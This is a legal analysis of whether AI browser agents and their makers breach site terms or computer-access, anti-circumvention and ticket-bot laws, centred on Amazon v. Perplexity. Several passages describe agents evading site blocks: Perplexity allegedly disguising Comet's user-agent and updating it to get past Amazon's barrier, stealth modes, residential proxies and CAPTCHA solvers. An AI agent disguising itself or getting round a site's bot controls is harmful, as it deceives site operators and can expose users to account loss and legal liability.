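A website would find it harder to avoid the ruling in *X v. Bright Data* by rewording its terms. X, formerly Twitter, also relied on a ban on scraping in its terms, and Judge William Alsup dismissed its complaint in May 2024. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X holds only a licence. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to decide who may copy those posts, it would be running a private copyright system that conflicts with the one Congress created. A contract under state law has to give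 way in such a conflict. That November he let X revise its complaint to pursue claims that automated traffic had impaired its servers. Those claims concern access to the servers rather than copying.

Other courts disagree about how far this reasoning goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a contract that limited what a buyer could do with a database of telephone listings, and found no conflict with copyright law. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which accused Google of copying its transcriptions, because the claim was in effect about copying. Chen and Alsup are trial judges, so their rulings don't bind other judges, even on the same court.

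Neither Bright Data ruling helps the kettle assistant much, because the assistant logs in to the user's account and places an order. The shop's complaint would be about those actions, not about copying. The rulings are more helpful to a company that sends agents to read thousands of public product pages, which most people would consider the more aggressive use.

### What a site can do about a breach

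A site's quickest remedy is to close the account, which it can do without going to court. Amazon reserves the right to close accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion". Ticketmaster may cancel tickets if it can't verify a buyer's information. On a help page that ContentIn quotes, LinkedIn warns members who use automation tools that they "risk having their accounts restricted or shut down". These penalties fall on the user, who might lose years of messages or purchases because of a setting the start-up chose, while the start-up and the vendor lose at most one customer. Closing accounts also works only if the site can tell which ones to close. National Law Review reported that LinkedIn had to sue unknown people for breach of its User Agreement after bots created thousands of fake profiles.

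To get compensation for a breach of its terms, a site has to prove a loss. Contract damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the agreement. If a user's agent buys a kettle from a shop whose terms ban agents, the shop would probably have made the same profit selling it to the user directly.

The difference may lie in advertising. Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, and an agent that goes straight to the product may never display the paid placements. If a person would have seen ten of them, each worth a cent to Amazon, the loss is ten cents. A million such orders would lose Amazon $100,000, but each user placed only one, and the company behind the agent may not be a party to the contract. A site that can't prove a loss can usually recover a token sum at most.

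Some sites try to avoid this problem by setting the damages for a breach in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects by automated means in a day. An agent doing a single task would never reach that threshold. Courts enforce damages set in advance only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty, and California law is stricter when the other party is a consumer.

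An injunction, a court order to stop, is more useful against a company than against one shopper. LinkedIn got a permanent injunction and a $500,000 judgment against hiQ through a settlement, so the sum doesn't show what loss a court would have found. Without a settlement, a site seeking an injunction must normally show harm that money can't repair, such as damage to its relations with customers. An injunction binds only the defendant and those who act with it. If a court stopped one start-up's assistant, the browser's vendor could still rent the same browser to others, unless it was working with that start-up.

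Amazon's dispute rules may keep such questions out of court. Since 14 August 2026, they have required individual arbitration for nearly all disputes with customers. A private arbitrator would therefore decide a claim against a customer for using an agent, and the decision would set no precedent for other customers' cases. Amazon is suing Perplexity in open court, but under computer-access laws, not for breach of contract. ZwillGen reports that the Ninth Circuit said its ruling in that case doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to prohibit agents explicitly, obtain conspicuous consent and keep records of warnings and blocks. Those steps would fix many of the weaknesses in a claim against a user, but they wouldn't create a contract with the agent's vendor.

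Breaking a site's terms is not by itself a crime. Contracts are private arrangements, and courts ordinarily remedy a breach by ordering compensation or performance, not punishment. If every breach were criminal, a company could create new crimes by editing a web page, and someone who gave a false age on a dating site could face prosecution. The US Supreme Court raised a similar worry in 2021 when it read the main federal computer-crime law, the CFAA, narrowly. The same act can still be a crime if a statute forbids it, as federal law does for some kinds of automated ticket buying. The prosecutor must then prove what the statute requires, and the site's terms are at most part of the evidence.

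## Does an agent's maker break computer-access law when the site has said no?

In the western United States, an agent's maker probably doesn't break computer-access law, even when the site has refused access, if the agent runs in a browser on the user's own computer. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on that basis in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (August 2026), but the court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place, and it limited its reasoning to Perplexity's Comet browser. Makers of agents that use cloud browsers are at greater risk, because a company's machine contacts the site instead of the user's.

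### What a site has to prove

In 1984 Congress passed the CFAA, the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers. At first it covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. Since 1996 it has also covered any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which includes practically every online shop. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company that loses enough money through a violation can sue.

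*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) lists what a company suing under this law must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or by going beyond the access it had, and obtained information from a protected computer that way. The loss must total at least $5,000 within a year.

California's computer-access law, the CDAFA, dates from 1987. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer.

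Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that courts have usually focused on whether access was authorised, because it was rarely in doubt who had accessed the computer. With a browser agent, this is often in doubt, because the user asks for a kettle, an AI model on a company's server chooses each click, and a browser sends the requests.

### The earlier cases

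*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the case that most worries makers of agents. Power ran a site that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go out through Facebook to its users' friends, with the users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

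The Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' consent until the letter arrived, but after that it also needed Facebook's permission. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and goes to the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown this person out, the friend's permission alone does not entitle them to return. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

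In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the CFAA more narrowly. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but his department forbade such searches. The Court ruled that he had not violated the CFAA, because a person "either can or cannot access a computer system" and a rule about the purpose of a search does not change that. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether the gate has to be technical or can also be a contract.

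The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to public web pages in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), after LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop copying members' public profiles. The court concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can open without a password, because those pages have no gate. It distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the data was behind Facebook's logins. In the Ninth Circuit's states, the maker of an agent that reads kettle prices without logging in is therefore fairly safe from the CFAA, even after a warning letter. The ruling doesn't protect the maker of the kettle assistant, because that assistant logs in to the user's account.

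*Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) concerned a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to people as they used the site normally. A federal trial judge in California ruled that the extension took data already sent to the users' computers and did not itself contact Facebook's servers.

Neither Facebook case fits Comet well. Power's own machines contacted Facebook, but Perplexity's machines don't contact Amazon. BrandTotal's extension only recorded what the user did, whereas Comet's Assistant clicks and types.

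### Amazon tells Perplexity to stay out

Amazon warned Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, before Comet's release, and repeated the warning once the Assistant began shopping in Amazon's store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of what happened next. On 19 August 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Amazon alleges, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get past it. Amazon contacted Srinivas twice more in September.

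On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop. Amazon accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its attempts to identify the agent. It also complained that Comet gives customers worse service, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon was using legal threats to block innovation. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and the CDAFA.

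Smith's opinion puts Perplexity's decision not to announce the Assistant in a user-agent string "at the core of the dispute". The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon's first successful block. The appeals court mentions that disagreement in a footnote but does not resolve it.

On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She had indicated at the hearing that the decision was close. In a short written order, she relied on *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". To meet the $5,000 loss requirement, she counted the many hours Amazon's employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet.

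The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). But Chesney had delayed the order for a week to allow an appeal, and the Ninth Circuit paused it before it could take effect on 17 March, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

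At the June hearing, Perplexity faced a sceptical panel that struggled with both sides' arguments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). On 4 August the same judges ruled for Perplexity and lifted the injunction.

### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop. Amazon replied that, unlike Safari, the Assistant decides what to do next on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's.

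Smith started with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. In federal law, "whoever" covers people and organisations. The Assistant is neither, however advanced it may be, so in law it is a tool. The Assistant therefore could not be the one who accessed Amazon, but somebody must have been using it, and that could have been Perplexity or the user.

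To decide between them, Smith used the definition of access from *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and Smith held that exchanging screenshots and instructions with the user's computer is not by itself entry. The user enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help.

That conclusion decided the CFAA claim. If Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it doesn't matter under the CFAA whether it had authorisation, so neither the warnings nor the missing user-agent string can make it liable. Smith also explained that *Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as an important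 step but notes that the court did not overrule *Power Ventures*.

Smith found further support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to Amazon's civil claim too, because the same words define the crime. Smith was also concerned that, if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of aiding a crime or conspiring to commit one. Smith doubted that Congress had intended to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

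#### The California claim

Amazon argued that the CDAFA defines access more broadly. Smith accepted that this might be right, but wrote that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and again concluded that it was the user.

This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because it does not explain why the user's role rules out Perplexity's. Two parties can cause the same event. The user causes the visit to Amazon by asking for a product, and Perplexity's servers arguably cause each click by choosing it. California courts could read the state's law differently, and the Ninth Circuit would normally have to follow a contrary ruling from the state's highest court.

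#### Harm to Amazon

The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said it could lose customers' goodwill because the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. Smith considered this too abstract and questioned how much customers would blame anyone but themselves for the Assistant's mistakes, since they had chosen to use it. On security, Perplexity argued that it had dealt with the risks and that Amazon's own expert had been unable to reproduce all of them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon.

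The judges did not give Perplexity's users a right to shop on Amazon through an agent. Under footnote 5 of the decision, Amazon can still rely on its terms of service against those users.

### What the judges left open

Smith limited the ruling to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon as the court filings described them. The panel did not decide:

- whether Perplexity could, on other facts, control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers;
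- whether Amazon's warnings had ended any authorisation that Perplexity had, since it never got that far;
- whether the cost of blocking an agent counts towards the $5,000 loss;
- whether Amazon has a case under another part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(4), which deals with fraud and which Chesney's order had not addressed;
- whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as tort law, for what the Assistant does.

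The point about control is the most important, because the path of the requests can't be the whole test. Suppose a criminal secretly takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to get into a bank's system. The criminal's own computer never contacts the bank, yet nobody would say the stranger broke in. Comet is different because the user installed it and asked it to shop. So the user's consent and control must matter as well as the path, although Smith's opinion offers little guidance on how much of either is enough.

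### Amazon tries again

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. Its best argument was that the user doesn't always choose the shop. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes the petition's example of a user who only says "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the pages. Amazon argued that this user never chose to visit its store, so Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions".

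The example exposes a real gap in the panel's reasoning, because the panel described a user shopping on Amazon with a tool's help. The gap would not matter for the kettle buyer, who named the shop, but someone who asks for paper towels from anywhere has left that choice to the software. This makes Perplexity's role larger, but the user still has a role, since they want the purchase made and have supplied the account. A person who sends a friend out for paper towels has not chosen a shop either.

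MLex (2026) reports that Amazon also objected that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Appeals courts must defer to a trial judge's findings of fact in such appeals. But the companies largely agreed on how Comet works, and whether those facts amount to "access" is mostly a question of what the CFAA means, on which an appeals court owes the trial judge no deference. *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a further worry that a ruling made under the wrong standard would "occupy the field" because there are so few other rulings.

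The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case went back to the trial court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The panel had relied on the agreed description of those servers. If Amazon can prove that the servers do more than Perplexity admitted, it can argue that this is the "different record" on which the judges had declined to rule. Constantin also says the new complaint relies on contract law rather than hacking law, unlike the original claims.

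The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from it. In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to Constantin, users saw a message saying that the agent's continued access violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". That wording relies on the user's contract, an argument that footnote 5 did not rule out.

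Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. If that storage is on Meta's servers and the agent logs in from there, a lawsuit over Muse would raise the question that the Ninth Circuit could avoid because of how Comet was designed.

### When the vendor's machine contacts the site

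Suppose the kettle shop writes to the start-up and its cloud-browser vendor, telling both to keep agents out, and the next day the assistant buys a kettle there. The user still asked for it and has a valid account, but now the vendor's machine contacts the shop.

| | *Power Ventures* | Comet | Cloud browser after a warning letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machine contacted the site | The company's | The user's | The vendor's |
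| Had the account holder agreed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Had the site told the company to stop? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main purpose of the visit | Promoting the company | The user's purchase | The user's purchase |
| Result under the CFAA | Company liable | Company probably not liable | Undecided |

The case for liability is that the vendor's computer entered the shop's system, in the plain sense of the definition Smith used, and did so without authorisation. Under *Power Ventures*, which still binds panels of the Ninth Circuit, the user's consent is not enough once the site has told the company to stop. *hiQ* does not help the vendor, because the assistant went behind a login.

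The shop would still have to prove that the vendor accessed its site intentionally, which is harder if the vendor rents out millions of browser sessions and may not know that one of them is visiting the shop. A letter that names the shop weakens that defence, since the vendor could then block the shop's address on its own machines. The shop might also struggle to show $5,000 in losses. Chesney accepted staff time spent on blocking, but the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the CFAA's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as damaged files, which an order for one kettle wouldn't cause.

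Under a strict rule about whose machine contacts the site, the defendant would also be a strange one: the vendor, which may know nothing about the purchase. The start-up designed the assistant, chose the vendor and perhaps turned on stealth mode, but it could use almost the same defence as Perplexity because its program only sends instructions to the vendor's browser. The CDAFA's ban on causing access seems to fit the start-up better, but Smith did not apply it to Perplexity, which also sent instructions.

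Everyday examples count against such a rule. Someone working from home may control an office computer remotely and use it to order a kettle at lunchtime. The employer's machine contacts the shop, but it would be odd to say the employer visited it. Similarly, Steel's customers can take over a cloud browser and make the payment themselves. Steel's machine then sends the order, even though a person made every click.

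Courts have faced similar questions in other areas of law. In comments added to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the *Cablevision* case, about a service that recorded television programmes on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, but it shows that a company can own a machine without being legally responsible for what a customer does with it.

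In Goldman's other example, by contrast, Ticketmaster won on several legal theories in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts are somewhat unclear, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG relayed their requests through its own IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. A cloud browser with a residential proxy helps its users in much the same way. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what a provider does for its users and to hold it responsible past some point, which nobody has defined yet.

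### Whose errand is it?

Wu, a former attorney at a corporate law firm, proposes a way to draw that line in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online digest. Wu argues that the Ninth Circuit's test will not last because agents are moving from users' computers to their providers' servers. Courts should instead ask whether the agent was acting for the user or the provider. They should presume that the provider shares the user's right of access when the agent is carrying out the user's task, but require the provider to have its own authorisation if it uses the session for its own ends.

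Part of Wu's argument comes from agency law, which limits a representative's authority to the assigned job and the steps it requires. A user who is allowed to enter an account can therefore authorize someone else to do a particular job there, but not to do whatever they like.

Wu also relies on *Van Buren*. In Wu's view, an account holder who picks the wrong software has broken a rule about how to enter, much as the police sergeant broke a rule about why he searched, and neither has gone through a closed gate. Because the CFAA is a criminal law, people need to know in advance what it forbids. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, guilt could depend on which computer an agent runs on, and a user may have no way to know which one that is.

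An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Oracle v. Rimini* (2018), gives this some support. Rimini Street maintained software for companies that had bought it from Oracle. It downloaded Oracle's support materials for those customers with automated tools, although Oracle's terms prohibited such tools. The court held that using a forbidden method does not violate the CDAFA if the taking itself is generally permitted. Rimini used its own tools, as a cloud vendor does. But Oracle objected to the method of downloading, while a shop that has banned a start-up's agent objects to any access by the agent.

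Under Wu's test, the start-up and the vendor clearly inherit the user's right to enter when they handle the kettle purchase, because they are doing what the user asked. They would still inherit that right if the start-up moved its browser from the user's laptop to a rented server, so the test is more stable than one based on the path of the requests.

Acting for a user wouldn't excuse everything that happens in a cloud browser. Suppose the assistant, while buying a kettle, also copied the prices of 500 others into the start-up's own database. That wouldn't be excused, because the user didn't ask for it and the purchase doesn't need it. Nor would a vendor be excused for logging in to a shop to test its stealth mode, because no user has sent it there. An assistant that steers paper-towel orders to whichever shop pays the start-up a commission would be harder to judge, because the user gets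 the paper towels but the choice of shop may have served the start-up.

The test also requires a shop to prove something it can't see, because its records show which pages the browser requested but not the instruction behind those requests. Wu accepts this difficulty and answers that the site can examine the requests and obtain the rest as evidence in a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, which can afford to sue, but a small shop would have to start an expensive lawsuit before it could find out whether it had a valid claim.

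The greater obstacle is *Power Ventures*, where the court required permission from both the users and Facebook. Wu's test could explain the result, because Power was running a promotion for itself, but the court did not rely on that distinction. A court that treats a cloud vendor as the one who accessed the site will therefore find it hard to reconcile Wu's presumption with *Power Ventures*. Wu can point out that the Perplexity panel treated the user as the one with access, which would avoid the problem, but the panel did so because of where Comet runs. For now the presumption is a proposal, and a vendor that relies on it is taking a risk.

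### Does disguise after a block change the answer?

On the panel's reasoning, the user was still the one who accessed Amazon, even if Perplexity gave Comet a false user-agent string, as Amazon alleges. A false string can mislead a shop about who is visiting, but it doesn't change whose computer contacts the site.

The disguise may matter as evidence of control, however. According to Amazon, one update from Perplexity got Comet past the barrier within a day. No user wrote or decided on that update. If Amazon can prove this, it can argue that Perplexity did more than supply a tool, at least in deciding whether the Assistant could get into the store. Amazon would still have to persuade a court that such control amounts to entering its servers, and every browser maker sends out updates that its users never asked for.

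Disguise is more likely to matter for a cloud browser, because the court may well reach the question of authorisation. Power's change of IP address counted against it on that question, because it showed that Power knew it was no longer welcome and continued anyway. But the judges added in a footnote that getting around an IP block is not, on its own, unauthorised access. A blocked visitor may not realise they have been blocked, or may think that a roommate with the same address caused the block.

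That caution makes sense for someone whose connection stops working for no obvious reason. It is less convincing for a vendor that sells residential proxies because sites block data-centre addresses. But even a vendor that expects blocks may not know that this particular shop has refused its customer. A letter would make the refusal clear, and an error message that names the agent might too.

Wu would treat the disguise as harmless if the agent is still doing the user's task. On this view, Amazon's block rejected only the customer's choice of software. The customer still had access to the account, because the password still worked. The block was therefore a term of service enforced by code.

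Amazon can reasonably answer that code that blocks a certain kind of visitor looks very much like a gate, and a technical one, the kind whose status *Van Buren* left in least doubt. But this argument is hard to limit, because a shop can also write code that rejects browsers with an ad blocker or a screen reader. If getting past any such code were a federal crime, a customer with a valid account could commit one by hiding an ad blocker from the shop. A court could avoid this by separating blocks on a person or company from blocks on a type of software, but an agent's maker is a company that reaches the site through a type of software, so the distinction is hardest to apply in cases about agents.

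Stealth mode can also keep a vendor from being warned. The kettle shop can't write to a vendor it doesn't know about, and in *Power Ventures* the court held Power liable only for what it did after Facebook told it to stop. A vendor whose agents are well disguised may therefore go years without receiving the letter that would put it at risk, while one that identifies its agents honestly could receive it in its first week.

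## Which other laws reach disguise and CAPTCHA solving?

A disguised agent can break other laws even where a claim under contract or computer-access law would fail. In the United States, the greatest legal risk to vendors is section 1201 of the copyright act, because it covers companies that sell tools for bypassing a digital lock as well as those who use them. Courts still disagree about when an anti-bot measure counts as a digital lock. The federal law on ticket bots applies only to event tickets, and a trespass claim usually requires harm to the site's computers. Britain and the EU also punish the supply of hacking tools, but only if the supplier had a guilty purpose or belief.

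### Section 1201: getting past a digital lock

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to stop piracy of films and software. One of its rules forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumvention includes avoiding or bypassing a measure without the copyright owner's authority, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Proskauer.

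A second rule, on trafficking, forbids making, offering or providing the means of circumvention. It applies to any product or service that is designed primarily for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. The rule also covers parts of products, so a court could judge a vendor's CAPTCHA solver separately from the browser that comes with it.

A successful claimant can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention and, unlike in a contract claim, doesn't have to prove a loss. If the kettle shop won such a claim over one CAPTCHA, the minimum award would be five times the user's $40 budget.

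This is one reason DMCA Section 1201 appeals to websites. *Relitigating hiQ Labs and Scraping Through the Lens of DMCA 1201 Anti-Circumvention* (McCarthy, 2026) gives three others: courts have largely closed off the CFAA for public pages, fair use may be no defence, and the trafficking rule lets a site sue sellers of CAPTCHA solvers and proxies directly.

#### Ticket software and a game bot

Ticketmaster's case against RMG, which sold software to ticket brokers, rested partly on section 1201. Samson writes in *Ticketmaster, LLC v. RMG Technologies, Inc., et al* that RMG advertised "stealth technology" that hid a customer's IP address so that the customer would "never get blocked by Ticketmaster".

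In October 2007 a federal judge in California ordered RMG to stop selling the software while the case continued. RMG argued that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA regulated ticket sales, not access to a copyrighted work. The judge disagreed because the page for buying tickets was a copyrighted work, and users had to pass the CAPTCHA to reach it. RMG was therefore probably trafficking in a circumvention tool, even though its brokers wanted tickets rather than copies of the page. Ticketmaster failed only on its CFAA claim, because it had not shown $5,000 of loss.

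Goldman, in *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, found this use of copyright law unexpected and hard to reconcile with earlier rulings that bypassing a password doesn't violate section 1201. But in 2018 another judge in the same district accepted that a CAPTCHA is a technological measure and let Ticketmaster's claim against the ticket broker Prestige go ahead.

A higher court has also applied section 1201 to bot detection. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game *World of Warcraft*. Blizzard, the game's maker, used software to detect such bots, and MDY sold its program with features to avoid detection. The court held MDY liable as a seller for the parts of the game that players could reach only through Blizzard's servers. It found no violation for the parts already stored on a player's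 computer, because the detection software didn't stop anyone from reaching those. The legal publisher Chambers explains that the court compared a measure that leaves another route open to locking a house's front door while its back door is open.

The Ninth Circuit also held that getting past an access control can violate section 1201 even if no copyright infringement follows. In 2004, the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had required a link to infringement. The Federal Circuit's rule would be much better for the start-up, because a user who buys a kettle doesn't infringe any copyright.

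#### Google v. SerpApi

SerpApi, a Texas company, sells Google search results to other businesses. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a test in code to visitors it doesn't recognise. A person's browser completes the test without the person noticing, while programs that send queries in bulk usually fail. Google alleges that SerpApi disguised its queries as human ones, and that it solved the test once and passed the resulting permission to browsers that had never taken the test.

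Google sued in December 2025 under section 1201 alone. On 20 July 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, chief judge of the federal trial court in northern California, dismissed the claims for two reasons, according to PPC Land. First, many results pages contain only links and facts, and a lock on those does not protect a copyrighted work. She dismissed that part permanently. Second, other pages show a copyrighted picture in an information box, but Google hadn't shown that the picture's owner authorised SearchGuard, as the statute requires. A licence to display the picture does not prove that authorisation.

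She rejected most of SerpApi's other arguments. She found that masking automated queries and sharing a solved test could count as circumvention, and that Google did not have to show that SerpApi "sold" the technology, because providing it as a service was enough. If SearchGuard had protected the right kind of work with the right permission, SerpApi might well have been liable for its disguise.

Google tried again in August with claims about licensed material. SerpApi (2026) replied that Google still had not identified a copyright owner who had authorised SearchGuard. On 9 November the judge agreed, rejecting all four sources of permission that Google had named. They included Google's licence from the discussion site Reddit and its own privacy policy, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to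 amend the complaint; otherwise the case would end for good. Schwartz points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

The damages rule produces absurd results at this scale. SerpApi, which has yearly revenue of a few million dollars, calculated that the $200 minimum for each violation Google counted would total $7.06 trillion.

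#### Reddit v. SerpApi

Reddit got a better result in a New York case that also involved SearchGuard. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) named SerpApi, Perplexity, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect pieces of Reddit posts from Google's results instead of paying for a licence.

On 31 July 2026, eleven days after the first Google ruling, a federal trial judge let the main section 1201 claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. The companies had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) quotes the judge, who answered by comparing SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a front door "for residents but not for other visitors". On this view, a measure that lets people in but blocks programs still controls access.

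The judge also found it plausible that Reddit had authorised SearchGuard, based on Reddit's agreements with its users and with Google. The copyright owner needed to approve only protective measures in general, not SearchGuard by name. Some of the excerpts were long enough for copyright protection, and Reddit had written tens of thousands of posts and comments itself.

Perplexity argued that it could not be liable for merely buying scraped data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). But Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran the queries itself. The judge held that, if so, Perplexity had itself circumvented SearchGuard, while SerpApi could be liable for supplying the tool.

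That reasoning counts against the start-up with the kettle assistant, because a start-up that configures a browser and sends it to a shop is more like Perplexity than like someone who buys a finished list of prices. The user seems safer because they only asked for a kettle and didn't choose how the assistant would get past the CAPTCHA.

The two SearchGuard cases conflict less than their results suggest. Both judges accepted that disguising a program as a person can be circumvention, and both asked whose works SearchGuard protected and with whose permission. But they disagreed about how much Reddit's arrangements with Google prove. Both were trial judges ruling on allegations, so SerpApi and Perplexity may still win in New York once there is evidence.

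#### How strong a shop's claim would be

The kettle shop would avoid Google's main difficulty if it wrote its own product descriptions and took its own photographs, because it would own the copyright and could authorise its own anti-bot service. It would have more trouble if the pictures came from manufacturers, or if the CAPTCHA protected a checkout page with little on it besides an address form.

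McCarthy's objection would still apply. He argues that SearchGuard controls how visitors reach a page and with what software, but doesn't lock up a work. If that is enough to invoke copyright law, any site could add a small obstacle and use the law to choose which programs its visitors may use. The facial-recognition comparison doesn't quite answer this, since a house is private, while the shop wants the public to read its product pages.

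A robots.txt file, at least, is not an access control. In the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, another New York judge compared such a file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

It is less clear whether section 1201 still covers CAPTCHAs now that software can solve them. Chambers notes that the RMG ruling relied on the inability of bots at the time to complete one, and doubts that courts will necessarily follow it. Sites can answer that the word "effectively" in the statute describes how a measure works, not how strong it is. In the DVD case *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York judge rejected the argument that section 1201 does not cover weak encryption.

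A vendor's advertising may matter as much as its engineering. Hyperbrowser's promise to get past bot detection closely resembles the slogan that hurt RMG. Browserbase's preferred word, "Verified", would give a claimant less to quote, but a judge would still look at what the feature does. In *craigslist v. Naturemarket* (2010), a federal court in California entered judgment against a company that sold automatic posting software and CAPTCHA credits for Craigslist, but the company hadn't defended itself, so the court heard only Craigslist's side.

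### The BOTS Act covers tickets only

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. It also bans reselling a ticket obtained that way if the reseller took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce it, but ticket sites and fans can't sue under it.

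The FTC brought its first cases under the BOTS Act in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in the New York area. It alleged that they bought tickets with automated software, got around CAPTCHAs, hid their IP addresses and used hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts under other names. The settlements set penalties of more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

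In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group. The FTC alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year, using thousands of accounts and masked IP addresses. It allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per buyer. The company said it used ordinary browsers, not bots. That may not help, despite the Act's name, because the text forbids circumvention and doesn't mention bots.

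A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster itself, which had stopped RMG in 2007, along with its parent, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers break its limits, and profited by reselling their tickets and giving them software to manage their stock.

The Act could also apply to an ordinary fan whose browser agent solves the CAPTCHA in front of a ticket queue and buys two seats where the limit is four. The fan has respected the limit, but the CAPTCHA may also protect the order of the queue, and the Act has no exception for small purchases. The FTC has instead gone after bulk resellers, who can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

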